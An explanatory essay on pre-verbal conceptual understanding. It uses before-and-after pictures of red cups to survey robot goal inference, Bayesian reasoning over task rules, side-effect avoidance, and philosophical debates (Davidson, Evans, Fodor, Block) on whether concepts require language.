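# Pre-verbal conceptual understanding: representing the start and end of a task without language

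## What does a pair of before-and-after pictures ask an agent to understand?

Pre-verbal conceptual understanding is the ability to grasp what happened in a scene, or what should happen in it, using concepts that do not depend on words. Psychologists look for it in infants who cannot yet speak. Some AI researchers want robots to have it, because a robot with it could take instructions from pictures and carry them out in places nobody had described to it.

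In an August 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dileep George, who works between neuroscience and AI, gave an example. Suppose you want someone to move all the red cups from the kitchen counter to another place, but you do not speak their language. You can show them one picture of how things are and another of how you want them. They then have to work out "what conceptually happened in those pictures". George called this skill "preverbal conceptual understanding".

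People are good at working out a task from before-and-after pictures. As *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2018) points out, IKEA and LEGO rely on this ability for their wordless assembly instructions. It is difficult for a machine because the kitchen where it has to work is usually not the one in the pictures. If it were, the agent could simply try to reproduce the second picture. A different kitchen might have another counter, five red cups instead of three, or evening light, so the agent has to learn something from the pictures that still applies there.

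### Four descriptions of one change

Suppose the first picture shows three red cups and a blue one on a counter, with an empty tray by the window. In the second picture the red cups stand on the tray and the blue cup has not moved.

The most literal description of the change is a list of the pixels that changed. At row 412, column 655, red became the pale grey of the counter, and tens of thousands of other pixels changed too. The list records every visible change, but it is useless in any other scene, which is why Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues reject this kind of description. It can fail even in the original kitchen. If a cloud dims the light between the two photographs, nearly every pixel changes, and the cups account for only a few of those changes.

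One can instead record where particular objects went: cup A moved 120 centimetres to the left, cup B 95 and cup C 110. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard task for testing household robots, makes this kind of description exact. It gives each rigid part of the scene a pose, meaning a location in three dimensions and an orientation, and defines the state of a room with *n* parts as the list of all *n* poses. The cloud does not affect this description, but the new kitchen still causes problems, because a point 120 centimetres to the left may lie in the sink, and a fourth red cup has no entry on the list. Measuring from the tray instead of from the starting point solves the problem of the sink but not that of the fourth cup.

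A rule over kinds of object cures both. In words, every red cup that starts on the counter ends on the tray. In logical form:

*For every x: if Cup(x), Red(x) and On(x, counter) are true at the start, then On(x, tray) is true at the end.*

The variable *x* stands for anything that meets the conditions, so the rule covers any number of cups, and it contains no coordinates. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (2023) specifies tasks in simulated scenes with the same components: types of object (an apple is a kind of fruit), true-or-false expressions about them, and the quantifiers "for all" and "exists". The rule about cups also depends on an unstated condition that everything else stays where it is. Without that condition, an agent could throw away the blue cup and still satisfy the rule. Applying the rule also requires perception, because the agent must still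 recognise a red cup under a yellow lamp.

The pictures also don't show the purpose of the task. You may be gathering the red cups to carry out to guests, or getting rid of them because they are chipped, and the pictures fit both explanations equally well. In a kitchen with no tray, an agent that knew about the guests could use a large plate, while an agent with only the rule would not know what to do. But the agent would have to infer the purpose from what it knows about kitchens and people, and a wrong guess could do more damage than no guess.

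| Description | Light changes | Five red cups, not three | Different kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed pixels | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| New positions of particular objects | Holds | Covers only the original three | Fails, since the measurements fit the old room |
| Rule over kinds of object | Holds if the agent still recognises red | Holds | Holds if there is a counter and a tray |
| Purpose, if the agent has guessed it | Holds | Holds | Holds, even without a tray |

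Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent should not try to match a goal picture pixel by pixel. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports that robots working from a photograph of the desired end state cope poorly with changes in lighting, background and the look of objects. It replaces the photograph with a hand-drawn sketch. The robot learned from 80,000 recorded demonstrations, each paired with a machine-made sketch of its final scene. When distracting objects were in view, human raters scored how well the result matched the goal, and the robot that worked from sketches did about 1.6 times as well on spatial match, and 1.5 times as well on meaning, as one that worked from photographs. This supports dropping pixel detail, but a sketch still shows a particular counter and particular cups, so the experiment provides no evidence about rules that cover kinds of objects.

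Photographs can also leave out information the agent needs. Batra and colleagues note that an object hidden in the goal picture could be anywhere out of view, and that a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing to go inside another. For example, a photograph of a closed cupboard doesn't show an agent that the cups should be inside.

### The terms of the task

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. An agent might store it as a photograph of the counter, a list of cup positions, or just the fact that three cups are on the tray. A *goal* is best understood as a set of states, since the cups can stand on the tray in any order. Batra and colleagues define success as reaching any state in a set of acceptable ones. One way to specify the set is to choose *predicates*, which are true-or-false properties or relations such as "the cup is on the tray". A state belongs to the set if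 every chosen predicate is true of it.

An *action* is something the agent can do to change the state, such as gripping a cup. The *dynamics* are the regular ways the world changes, by itself or when the agent acts. For example, a cup released above the tray drops onto it, and hot coffee cools whatever anyone does. Mathematically, the dynamics are Pr(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action. *Planning* is the search for a series of actions that leads from the start state to a goal state. Here the actions are reach, grip, lift, carry and release, repeated for each cup. A *world model* is a learned predictor of how the state will change if the agent takes given actions. An agent with a world model can predict that a stack of five cups would topple, without having to build the stack and break any cups.

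An *embedding* is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, a sentence or a state. In a useful embedding, two photographs of cups on a tray get similar lists even if their pixels have little in common, so the distance between lists can stand in for the amount of work left to do. *Grounded World Model* (2026) gives the form that earlier systems used, ‖*ẑ* − enc(*o*)‖, in which *ẑ* is the predicted embedding of the future state and enc(*o*) is the embedding of the goal image *o*. The planner looks for actions that make this distance small. (*Grounded World Model* itself replaces the goal image with a sentence.)

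A *vision-language model* is a neural network trained on images and text together that answers questions about images. One could give it both kitchen photographs and ask in words what moved. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes most systems that combine language with other inputs as turning an image into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and passing them to a language model. Such a system would therefore answer correctly about the cups with the help of language.

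In *Rearrangement*, a goal image shows the agent's own room in the desired state. When George's two pictures are used for a different kitchen, they are only an example of the change. The agent has to find a transformation rule *R* that turns the pictured start state into the pictured end state, apply *R* to the kitchen in front of it to get a goal, and then plan towards that goal. Ordinary planning towards a goal image needs only the last step.

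### What it takes to have a concept

The rule about red cups is built from concepts such as "cup", "red" and "on", and is itself a concept. *Behavior Is Everything* (Hay, Stark and colleagues, 2018) defines a concept as knowledge that an agent abstracts from one context to reuse in others. This definition fits the kitchen task well, but it does not give an observer a way to check whether an agent has the concept.

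In *From Action to Abstraction* (2018), a plain-language account of that research, the same group at Vicarious proposed that an agent has a concept if it can detect that the concept holds and can bring it about. Their main example was containment. In a small simulated world, an agent that could see only the squares right around it learned to check whether it was inside a container by feeling for a wall on the right and then on the left. Another learned to get inside a container. It climbed into a nearby object, found a hole in the side, climbed out and went into the intact container next to it. An agent would pass this test for "on the tray" if, in an unfamiliar kitchen, it could tell whether a cup was on a tray and put it there if it was not.

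The second half of the test checks that the agent didn't pass the first half by matching appearances alone. From some angles, a cup held in front of a tray looks just like a cup on it. An agent that has learned only the appearance will accept either, but a cup held in front of the tray will fall when the agent lets go. Similarly, Mandler (1992) argued in *How to Build a Baby* that a baby who can tell trucks from horses may be going by appearance alone, without any notion of what kind of thing either is. Mandler's solution differed in requiring some rudimentary idea of the kind of thing. Mandler thought infants get much of this from watching objects rather than handling them.

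The test suits relations like "in" and "on", which an agent can create in a few seconds. It suits "dog" and "forest" badly, because few people who can recognise a forest can produce one, yet Vicarious counted both, along with death, among its examples of concepts. The test also looks too easy unless it requires reusing the concept in new contexts, because a thermostat can detect that a room is warmer than 20 degrees and bring that about. For cups and trays, the test is reasonable and probably better than asking for a label.

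The test treats concepts as abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists this as one of three main views. The other two are that concepts are mental representations (things in the mind that stand for other things) and that they are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the representational view is now standard among cognitive scientists. Someone who holds that view can still use the test by treating the ability as evidence of a mental representation that explains it.

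### Three meanings of "without language"

The person looking at the pictures in George's example is presumably an adult who is fluent in a language other than yours. Success would therefore show that people can understand a change without exchanging words about it, but not that they could have formed the concept "cup" or "on" before they had any words. Showing that would require a different kind of evidence.

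In the strict sense, a *pre-verbal* concept is one that a child has before it has language. Children begin to learn their first spoken words at about ten months, and Mandler reasons that if learning those words depends on earlier concepts, children must have those concepts by then.

Someone is *non-verbal* if they are not using language now, whether or not they learned it in the past. The most informative cases are people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which such people could still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others think. This is good evidence that thinking can continue without language, but much weaker evidence that it can begin without language, since these people had spoken for most of their lives.

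"Never trained on language" describes machines, and their nearest natural counterparts are animals that have no language. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion images from the web, without the captions. The training was still not entirely free of language, because a filter they ran over the images found that about half contained writing, on signs, labels and diagrams. The networks processed this text as shapes, and training on the images that contained it made them better at tasks that involve reading.

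Vicarious' *A Thought is a Program* (2019) describes the concepts in its robot system as ones that "can be thought of as pre-verbal". The robot had no language component, though its makers hoped to add one later, so "pre-verbal" here does not mean that it was at an early stage of learning to talk.

Researchers have tried three main ways of giving a machine concepts that do not come from text. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues store a concept as a program, a sequence of elementary steps, such as attending to an object, gripping it and moving it, that turns the first picture into the second. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) use embeddings in *V-JEPA 2*. Their network learns from video how scenes change, and a robot arm then chooses actions whose predicted result lies close to the embedding of a goal image. Hay and colleagues let an agent learn abstractions from the effects of its own actions,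 so that "inside a container" comes to mean a certain pattern of movements the agent can and cannot make.

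## How can the agent tell which change was meant?

The agent can't be certain from a single state pair, because many rules lead from the same start picture to the same end picture. Suppose three red cups stand near the edge of the counter with two blue cups behind them, and in the second picture the red cups are on the tray by the window. You may have meant "move the red cups", but "move everything red" and "move the cups nearest the edge" would produce the same second picture. The destination is also ambiguous, since the cups may belong on the tray, by the window, or just away from the blue ones. No number of pictures will exclude every alternative, because one can always invent another rule, such as that red cups move only in the afternoon. The program-learning system of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also settles on wrong rules when it has too few examples.

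### Ruling out rules with more pictures

One way to handle this is to give each rule a *prior* probability, meaning how plausible it is before the agent sees the pictures, and then to update it with Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

Here *h* is a rule and *d* is the evidence, which is the pictures. P(*d* | *h*) is the *likelihood*, the probability of that evidence if *h* is the right rule. The sum runs over all the rules under consideration and makes their probabilities add up to 1. A rule and a start picture together determine which objects move, so the likelihood is 1 if the end picture agrees with the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

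The table follows four rules about which objects to move, with made-up priors.

| Rule | Prior | First pair, nothing else red in view | First pair, with a red plate that stays put | After a second pair, with new cups in new places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Red things | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The cups nearest the edge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| These three objects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |

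If the cups are the only red objects in view, the first pair doesn't change the probabilities. If a red plate is also in view and stays on the counter, that rules out "red things", and dividing the other three priors by their total of 0.7 gives the new probabilities. In the second pair, different red cups move from the back of the counter to the tray while blue cups at the edge stay, which only "red cups" predicts.

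The agent can decide whether to move an object in a new kitchen without committing to one rule, by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that would move it. After the first pair without the plate, a red cup at the back of the new counter gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and a red bowl gets 0.3. A cautious agent might move the cup and leave the bowl. Oddly, seeing the plate stay put lowers the cup's probability from 0.7 to 0.57, because it eliminates one of the two rules that would move the cup.

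The final 1 in the table means only that no other rule on the list survives. If the red cups in both pairs also happened to be dirty, "dirty cups" would fit just as well, but an agent that never considered dirt would not notice. I expect such missing rules to be the bigger problem in practice. Bayes' rule ranks only the rules an agent can already express, so an agent without the concept "cup" can't give any probability to a rule about cups.

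### When someone chooses the examples

So far the agent has learned only by eliminating rules, but it can learn more if it knows how the examples were chosen. Suppose the kitchen has three red cups and three other red objects, and you move two things picked at random from everything your rule covers. Both turn out to be red cups. If a rule covers |*h*| objects, each pick has probability 1/|*h*|. The probability of both picks is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 under "red cups" and 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 under "red things". Both rules fit, but the picks are four times as likely under the narrower one. (This assumes you can pick the same cup twice. If you can't, they are five times as likely.) With the priors from the table, the odds become 16 to 3 in favour of "red cups", or about 84% if these are the only two candidates.

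Psychologists call this the *size principle*. Among rules that fit the examples, those that cover fewer things gain probability, and they gain more with every example. Someone who meant all red things would be unlikely to keep picking cups.

The size principle depends on the examples coming from the concept itself, which *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls strong sampling. Under weak sampling, you would pick objects at random from the whole kitchen and then indicate whether each one belongs on the tray. Two red cups would then be equally likely under both rules, so they would not favor the narrower one. The original state pair gives no size bonus either, because every object the rule covers has already moved.

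People only partly follow the size principle. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum in which children and adults extended a new word to fewer things after three examples than after one, as the principle predicts. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people applied it inconsistently, though more often when told that the examples came from the concept.

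A teacher can do better than picking at random. Shafto and colleagues describe teaching with two equations, each of which depends on the other:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) = P_teacher(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P_teacher(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner interprets the examples knowing this. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples, and the researchers fixed it at 1.

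Suppose a counter holds one red cup and one red plate, and the learner starts out thinking that "red cups" and "red things" are equally likely to be your rule. You move the cup. A learner who thinks you picked at random from what your rule covers gives "red cups" a probability of 2/3. If you meant "red things" and expected this response, you would move the plate three times out of four, because only "red things" covers the plate. A learner who knows that raises the probability of "red cups" to 4/5. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 6/7, then 8/9, and so on toward certainty. In effect, the learner reasons that you would have moved the plate if you had meant "red things". People may well reach such conclusions without going through the rounds.

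Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help someone else guess where it was. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were at the corners, and 97% of the points they marked outside were close to the boundary. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen their points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, although a computer had generated them. Learners who chose their own points showed no such preference. This difference fits the theory, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean because the two groups saw different points.

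Good teaching examples also tend to be simple. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all of them. In one case, a plain necklace fitted 13 wrong sets of patterns, while a more varied one fitted 46. The teachers' necklaces were simpler than random valid ones, and the 295 learners in a second experiment did best with necklaces that people had made. Even so, learners recovered only about one pattern in three on average. I take this to mean that the best picture for the kitchen task is the one with the fewest wrong readings, which isn't always the tidiest. For example, leaving the red plate in view makes the picture more cluttered but excludes a wrong rule.

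Learners can also go wrong by treating an example as a lesson. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and others in which ten-month-old infants watched someone repeatedly hide a toy under one container and then hide it under another. Infants often keep searching under the first container. They did so more when the adult had called their name and looked back and forth between them and the container. One interpretation is that they took the hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs. If so, some of this reasoning about teachers, and the mistakes it causes, begins before children can speak.

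### Goals learned from demonstrations

An early robot learned from almost exactly the kind of evidence George described. In *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), five people with no robotics expertise taught a humanoid robot called Simon five tidying tasks, such as putting markers on a shelf or green tea bags on the right side of a table. Each person demonstrated each task eight times, moving one object per demonstration. Simon ignored the movement and compared only the start state with the end state.

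Simon had no words for colours, objects or places, only seven measurements of each object: height, width, area, number of corners, colour, and position relative to the robot and to the shelf. It used the measurements that changed to work out what the task had to achieve, and the object's starting measurements to work out which objects the task applied to. It then checked how much each measurement varied across the examples. If tea bags ended up at any depth on the table but always on the right, only the side mattered. Simon accepted new values within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, and the accepted range became a concept that it could reuse in later tasks. The researchers supplied names such as "green" and "on the shelf" afterwards.

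They used the first two tasks to form concepts and the other three to test them. The reused concepts accounted for 86%, 77% and 75% of the demonstrations in the test tasks, compared with 84%, 75% and 73% for ranges learned from scratch. The main advantage of reuse was that it needed fewer examples. Learning "on the shelf" from scratch took at least four examples, because the shelf is a rectangle, but if Simon already had the concept, it could recognise it from one. On the last task, learning from scratch took about 17 examples to catch up.

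These percentages measure how many correct demonstrations a learned goal fits, so they don't penalise a goal for being too broad. "Anywhere on the table" would score very well. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that Simon had formed some overly broad concepts, and suggested pruning them. They had also set Simon to choose more specific concepts when several fitted, which is similar in spirit to the size principle.

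Simon also learned a condition that nobody had intended to teach. To show that green tea bags go to the right, people naturally started with tea bags on the left, so Simon concluded that the task applied only to tea bags on the left. This was a mistake, since a tea bag in the middle should move too, but it happened to help with a later task that involved the left side of the table.

More recent robots can consider far richer goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a vision-language model watched one to three demonstrations and proposed explanations of the person's intent, written as short programs. A planner then scored each explanation by how sensible the person's actions would be given that intent. The score includes a bonus for specificity. If a person keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, when most of the easy ways to move it there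 would tip it, then "keep it upright" was probably part of the task. With new layouts and objects, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning with a vision-language model alone after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

This is good evidence for inferring intent instead of copying movements, but the method doesn't show that an agent could do it without language, because its guesses about what people want come from a model trained on text. It also uses the whole demonstration, which can show a detour that two pictures can't. A detour suggests an intermediate goal if a shorter route was available. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction: a goal image is enough when only the visible endpoint matters, while a demonstration can also convey a path or an order. But in a laundry study that the survey describes,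 robots given demonstrations sometimes made the wrong fold, and language was more reliable.

An uncertain agent can also ask. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) watches what a person does so it can help them cook, and asks a question only if it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. When it can tell that the person is making pasta but not which dish, it asks whether they want red or white sauce. An agent unsure about the red bowl could also ask, or hold up the bowl if it has no words.

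### What has to stay as it was

An agent that has the right rule about red cups may still not know what else it is allowed to change. Some variation is harmless, like the order of the cups on the tray, and *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that a robot could pick whichever acceptable arrangement is easiest. Other changes would be serious, like knocking over a vase if the new kitchen has one between the counter and the tray. The pictures show that the blue cups stayed put, but neither picture contains a vase. AI researchers call the need to specify what stays the same, as well as what changes, the *frame problem*.

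Telling the agent to change as little as possible isn't enough, because some side effects are fine or even necessary, and the world also changes by itself. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, suggested that the agent look at the present state of the room, which already reflects what people want because they have been living there. If a vase stands unbroken where people often walk, they have probably been taking care to avoid it. In a similar example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a carpet on a convenient route is still pristine, so people must have been walking around it, and the robot should too.

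The method imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the room before the robot arrived. Alice's preferences are a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. For each possible θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state *s*₀:

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(history ending in *s*₀ | θ)

It looks for the preferences θ that make *s*₀ most likely, and combines them with the robot's assigned task. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of the likely histories would end with a broken one, so an intact vase is evidence that she did mind.

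Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated grid worlds. Their robot was told only to reach a door, and it walked around a vase in its way. In another room, a toy train ran along a track. The robot left the train alone because it could infer nothing about Alice's wishes from the train's position, while a robot penalised for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. When the train needed a battery, their robot supplied one, while robots with general penalties for side effects let the train run down. Their robot also picked apples without any instruction after seeing two in a basket.

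In the last test, the robot broke a vase. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided breaking it. The method also requires a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. Two apples in the basket suggest that she wants apples if she had only a few minutes, but that she is indifferent to them if she had all day.

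These experiments assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed the second assumption by learning the features, and trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. A simulated cheetah learned to balance on its front leg from a single state, though somewhat unsteadily, but needed 50 states to learn to jump well. The states included the speeds of the joints, which a photograph doesn't show. For running backwards, trying to stay close to the observed state worked much better than reconstructing the past, scoring about 12,400 against 5,700. This suggests that simulating the past is useful only when the observed state doesn't already make the goal obvious.

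Kitchens are harder because their state doesn't always reflect what anyone wants. As Lindner and colleagues note, a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, and several people with different wishes may have shaped it. The red cups' presence on the counter suggests that someone wanted them there, but you are using the pictures to ask the agent to move them. Shah and colleagues added the two sets of preferences together and adjusted the balance between them. They suggested that a better method would separate what Alice was trying to do from what she was careful not to disturb and keep only the second, or have the robot ask her about the conflict.

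## Does having a concept require language?

An agent can consider the rule "move the red cups" only if it has the concepts "red" and "cup". Some philosophers have argued that nothing can have concepts without language. If they are right, George's phrase "preverbal conceptual understanding" is a contradiction, and a robot without language that moved the correct cups would not have understood the pictures.

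### Davidson's argument about belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for this view, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). It is about belief, but it extends to concepts because Davidson thought that having a concept involves being able to form beliefs with it. It has three premises:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many related ones.
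2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has a language.

The second and third premises are enough to show that a creature without language has no beliefs. The first only makes animal beliefs look doubtful. Davidson discussed a dog that barks up an oak after a cat that has gone up another tree. It seems natural to say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it's hard to say whether the dog believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, since a dog presumably has no beliefs about the age of trees. One can accept this and still credit the dog with a belief. It may think of the oak as something like "tall thing that cats go up", and it could have that idea even though English has no word for it.

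Davidson defended the second premise with an example that the blog Notes from the Wired recounts. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find none, you are surprised, but you would not be if you had no belief about a coin. Davidson concluded that surprise involves noticing that what you believed differs from what is true, and that noticing this requires a belief about a belief.

But a much simpler process would also produce something like surprise. A robot with a world model could predict that a cup is on the tray, see it on the floor, and revise its prediction. It would represent the cup but not its own beliefs. Davidson could answer that this isn't real surprise, but then the example no longer supports the premise, because it is an open question whether wordless creatures, or even most adults, represent their own beliefs when they are surprised.

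The philosopher Adina Roskies disputes the argument that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. She argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that the premises are all true only if its meaning changes between them, which makes the argument invalid. For example, perhaps every believer must be able to correct its mistakes, but that doesn't take language. Thinking "my belief was false" may take language, but it isn't clear why every believer must be able to think it.

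As for the third premise, Davidson thought that people get the idea of objective truth by talking to each other about things they can both see and finding that they sometimes disagree. This is plausible as one way to get it, but Davidson admitted in "Rational Animals" that he didn't know how to show it was the only way, though he had no idea what another would be. Another way might be to watch somebody else make a mistake, such as looking for cups in a cupboard after you have seen them removed. Psychologists can test for this without words, so the third premise is partly an empirical claim. Language may well make it possible to reflect on one's own beliefs, as Davidson's argument suggests, but the argument doesn't show that an agent needs this ability to have the concept "cup".

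### Thoughts made of reusable parts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Evans allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as that a cup is a prime number. On this view, a thought has parts, and each part is an ability the thinker can use in other thoughts. An agent that knows ten kinds of object and ten places to put them needs only 20 such abilities to represent all 100 pairings.

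Suppose an agent can represent red cups going to the tray and blue plates going to the shelf, but cannot represent blue plates going to the tray. By Evans's generality constraint, it doesn't have the concept "goes to the tray". It has a single unit, "red-cups-to-tray", which seems to have parts only because we describe it in English. The constraint is about what the agent can represent, so an agent whose gripper is too narrow for plates could still meet it. Moving blue plates to the tray correctly is little evidence of the concept if the agent has practised doing so, because it could have stored a separate response for each combination.

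*Putting Thoughts to Work* (Camp, 2009) argues that even without language, thoughts can have parts that recombine as the words in sentences do. On Camp's account, a creature has concepts if it can recombine many of its representations and use them when the things they represent aren't present. Both abilities come in degrees. Language greatly extends them, but a creature can also develop them by working out how to get something that is out of sight or out of reach.

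Vervet monkeys are near the bottom of this scale. They have different alarm calls for different predators, and each call leads to its own kind of escape. Camp describes this as a system, but a thin one, because each call is an independent unit. An agent with one fixed routine for red cups and another for blue plates would be no higher on the scale. Some monkeys' knowledge of social rank may be further up. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, cites Camp's proposal that monkeys represent rank in a branching structure, which lets them infer that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. A monkey could put any individual anywhere in such a structure, but could use the structure only for rank.

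Camp's version seems more useful than Evans's for judging robots and infants, since a strict test doesn't distinguish an agent that fails one combination in a hundred from one that fails 98. But under Camp's version, the question of whether an agent has a concept sometimes has no yes-or-no answer.

### What wordless thinking might consist of

If thoughts have parts, a thinker without language needs some way to store and combine those parts. Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) proposed that the mind has a built-in code with something like a grammar, which nobody speaks. One of Fodor's arguments was that to learn the word "red", a child has to guess which things it applies to, and cannot frame that guess in the language it has yet to learn. To guess that "red" applies to red things, the child must already be able to represent red things, so the concept comes before the word. Fodor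 concluded from this that all simple concepts are innate, a claim that is less plausible for "tray" than for "red".

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, defend the inner code without relying on that argument. They list six properties of a language of thought and survey evidence for them from several branches of psychology, including work on infants and animals. The code has discrete parts, so "red" and "cup" are separate symbols. A symbol stays the same in any role, so "cup" means the same in "the cup is on the tray" and "the tray is on the cup". The symbols combine into structures that attribute a property to a thing. The code has logical operators such as "not" and "or". Thoughts in the code can be used in inferences on any subject, and the symbols can stand for abstract categories without any detail about appearance. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat these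 properties as a cluster, so a system may have some without the others.

Critics have questioned how much this establishes and whether it's true of people. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts that thoughts have structure but rejects Fodor's stronger claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He reads Quilty-Dunn and colleagues as defending only the first claim, which a neural network could in principle also satisfy. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human thinking fits poorly even with separate parts, stable roles and logical operators, and that the language-of-thought hypothesis describes how thinking ought to work.

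In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) argues that concepts don't need a code separate from perception. When you look at a red cup, attention selects part of what you perceive, such as the colour, and memory stores that part. Many such memories together form a *simulator*, which can later re-run some of the original perception. Thinking about red with nothing red in view is a partial re-run of seeing it. Simulators also combine, so someone who has seen red cups and blue plates can imagine a red plate. Applying the simulator for red to an object amounts to judging that the object is red. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the re-run in such theories can include movements and emotions as well as sights. For instance, the concept "dog" would draw on what it was like to stroke one.

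The idea that re-running a perception can serve as a concept faces an old difficulty, which Block (2023) discusses in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* using George Berkeley's example of a triangle. A mental image of a triangle with two equal sides can stand for triangles in general only if something marks the equal sides as irrelevant. Likewise, a re-run of a scarlet cup can stand for red only if something marks the exact shade as irrelevant. Block suggests that this marker could count as part of the representation. A re-run that includes such a marker is no longer purely perceptual and starts to resemble one of Fodor's symbols.

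In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez accepts thought without language but puts limits on it. According to Stephen Butterfill's review, Bermúdez takes the content of such a belief to be whatever would have to be true for the creature's desires to be satisfied. An agent that reaches into the left cupboard for a red cup believes that there is one in there, because that would make the reach succeed. On this account the barking dog also has a belief, though not one fine enough to distinguish "the oak" from "the oldest tree in sight".

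The limits come from logic, through an argument that Butterfill reconstructs in two steps. Thinking a thought that contains "not" requires thinking about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. That in turn requires thinking about sentences, so "not" requires language. Bermúdez gives wordless creatures simpler substitutes, such as treating "present" and "absent" as a pair of opposites. Carruthers, in another review, *Thinking without Words*, calls the approach extremely cautious because it allows animals at best a "proto-rationality" quite unlike the human kind.

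Both steps are open to question. An agent that finds one cupboard empty and turns to the other is using something like "not", but it could do so by following a rule, without thinking about truth. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* disputes the second step's claim that people must put a thought into inner speech before they can think about it. It calls this claim psychologically unrealistic and argues that if the words have to display the thought's exact structure, inner speech is either superfluous or wrongly described. Even if Bermúdez is right, the kitchen task could mostly do without "not". An agent that lacked it could still represent "move the red ones", though not "move everything that isn't blue".

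### Can you see red without the concept "red"?

Block argues that sorting cups by colour may be evidence only of colour perception, not of colour concepts. In Block's terms, a colour category is perceptual if shades within it look alike in a way that shades on either side of its boundary do not, as in the stripes of a rainbow. It is a concept only if it has a role in reasoning, deciding or similar thinking. Citing studies of infants, Block argues that perceptual colour categories can occur without colour concepts.

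At four to six months, infants distinguish colours almost as well as adults. They move their eyes to a coloured disc faster if the background belongs to a different category, such as blue on green, than if it is another shade of the same colour, even when the measured difference between disc and background is equal. In other experiments, researchers show one colour until infants get bored, then add a new one. Infants prefer the new colour if it belongs to a different category. Skelton and colleagues used this method in 2017 to map five infant categories, which correspond roughly to red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

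Infants seem much worse at using colour in thought. Wilcox (1999) showed them an object passing behind a screen barely wide enough to hide it. At four and a half months, they looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, as if surprised. They did not look longer when a red ball went in and a green one came out until they were eleven and a half months old. Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000) showed 12-month-olds two objects that came out from behind a screen one at a time and went back. When the screen rose, the infants looked longer if an object had the wrong shape, but not if it had the wrong colour. They had to remember the first object for about four seconds, too long for a lingering visual impression, so Block infers that they held its shape in working memory, the short-term store used in reasoning.

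Block concludes that infants between about six and eleven months old see colour categories without activating colour concepts, and therefore that seeing a category doesn't require a concept of it. Block thinks the same is true of adults, partly because some people with brain damage lose their colour concepts but keep normal colour vision.

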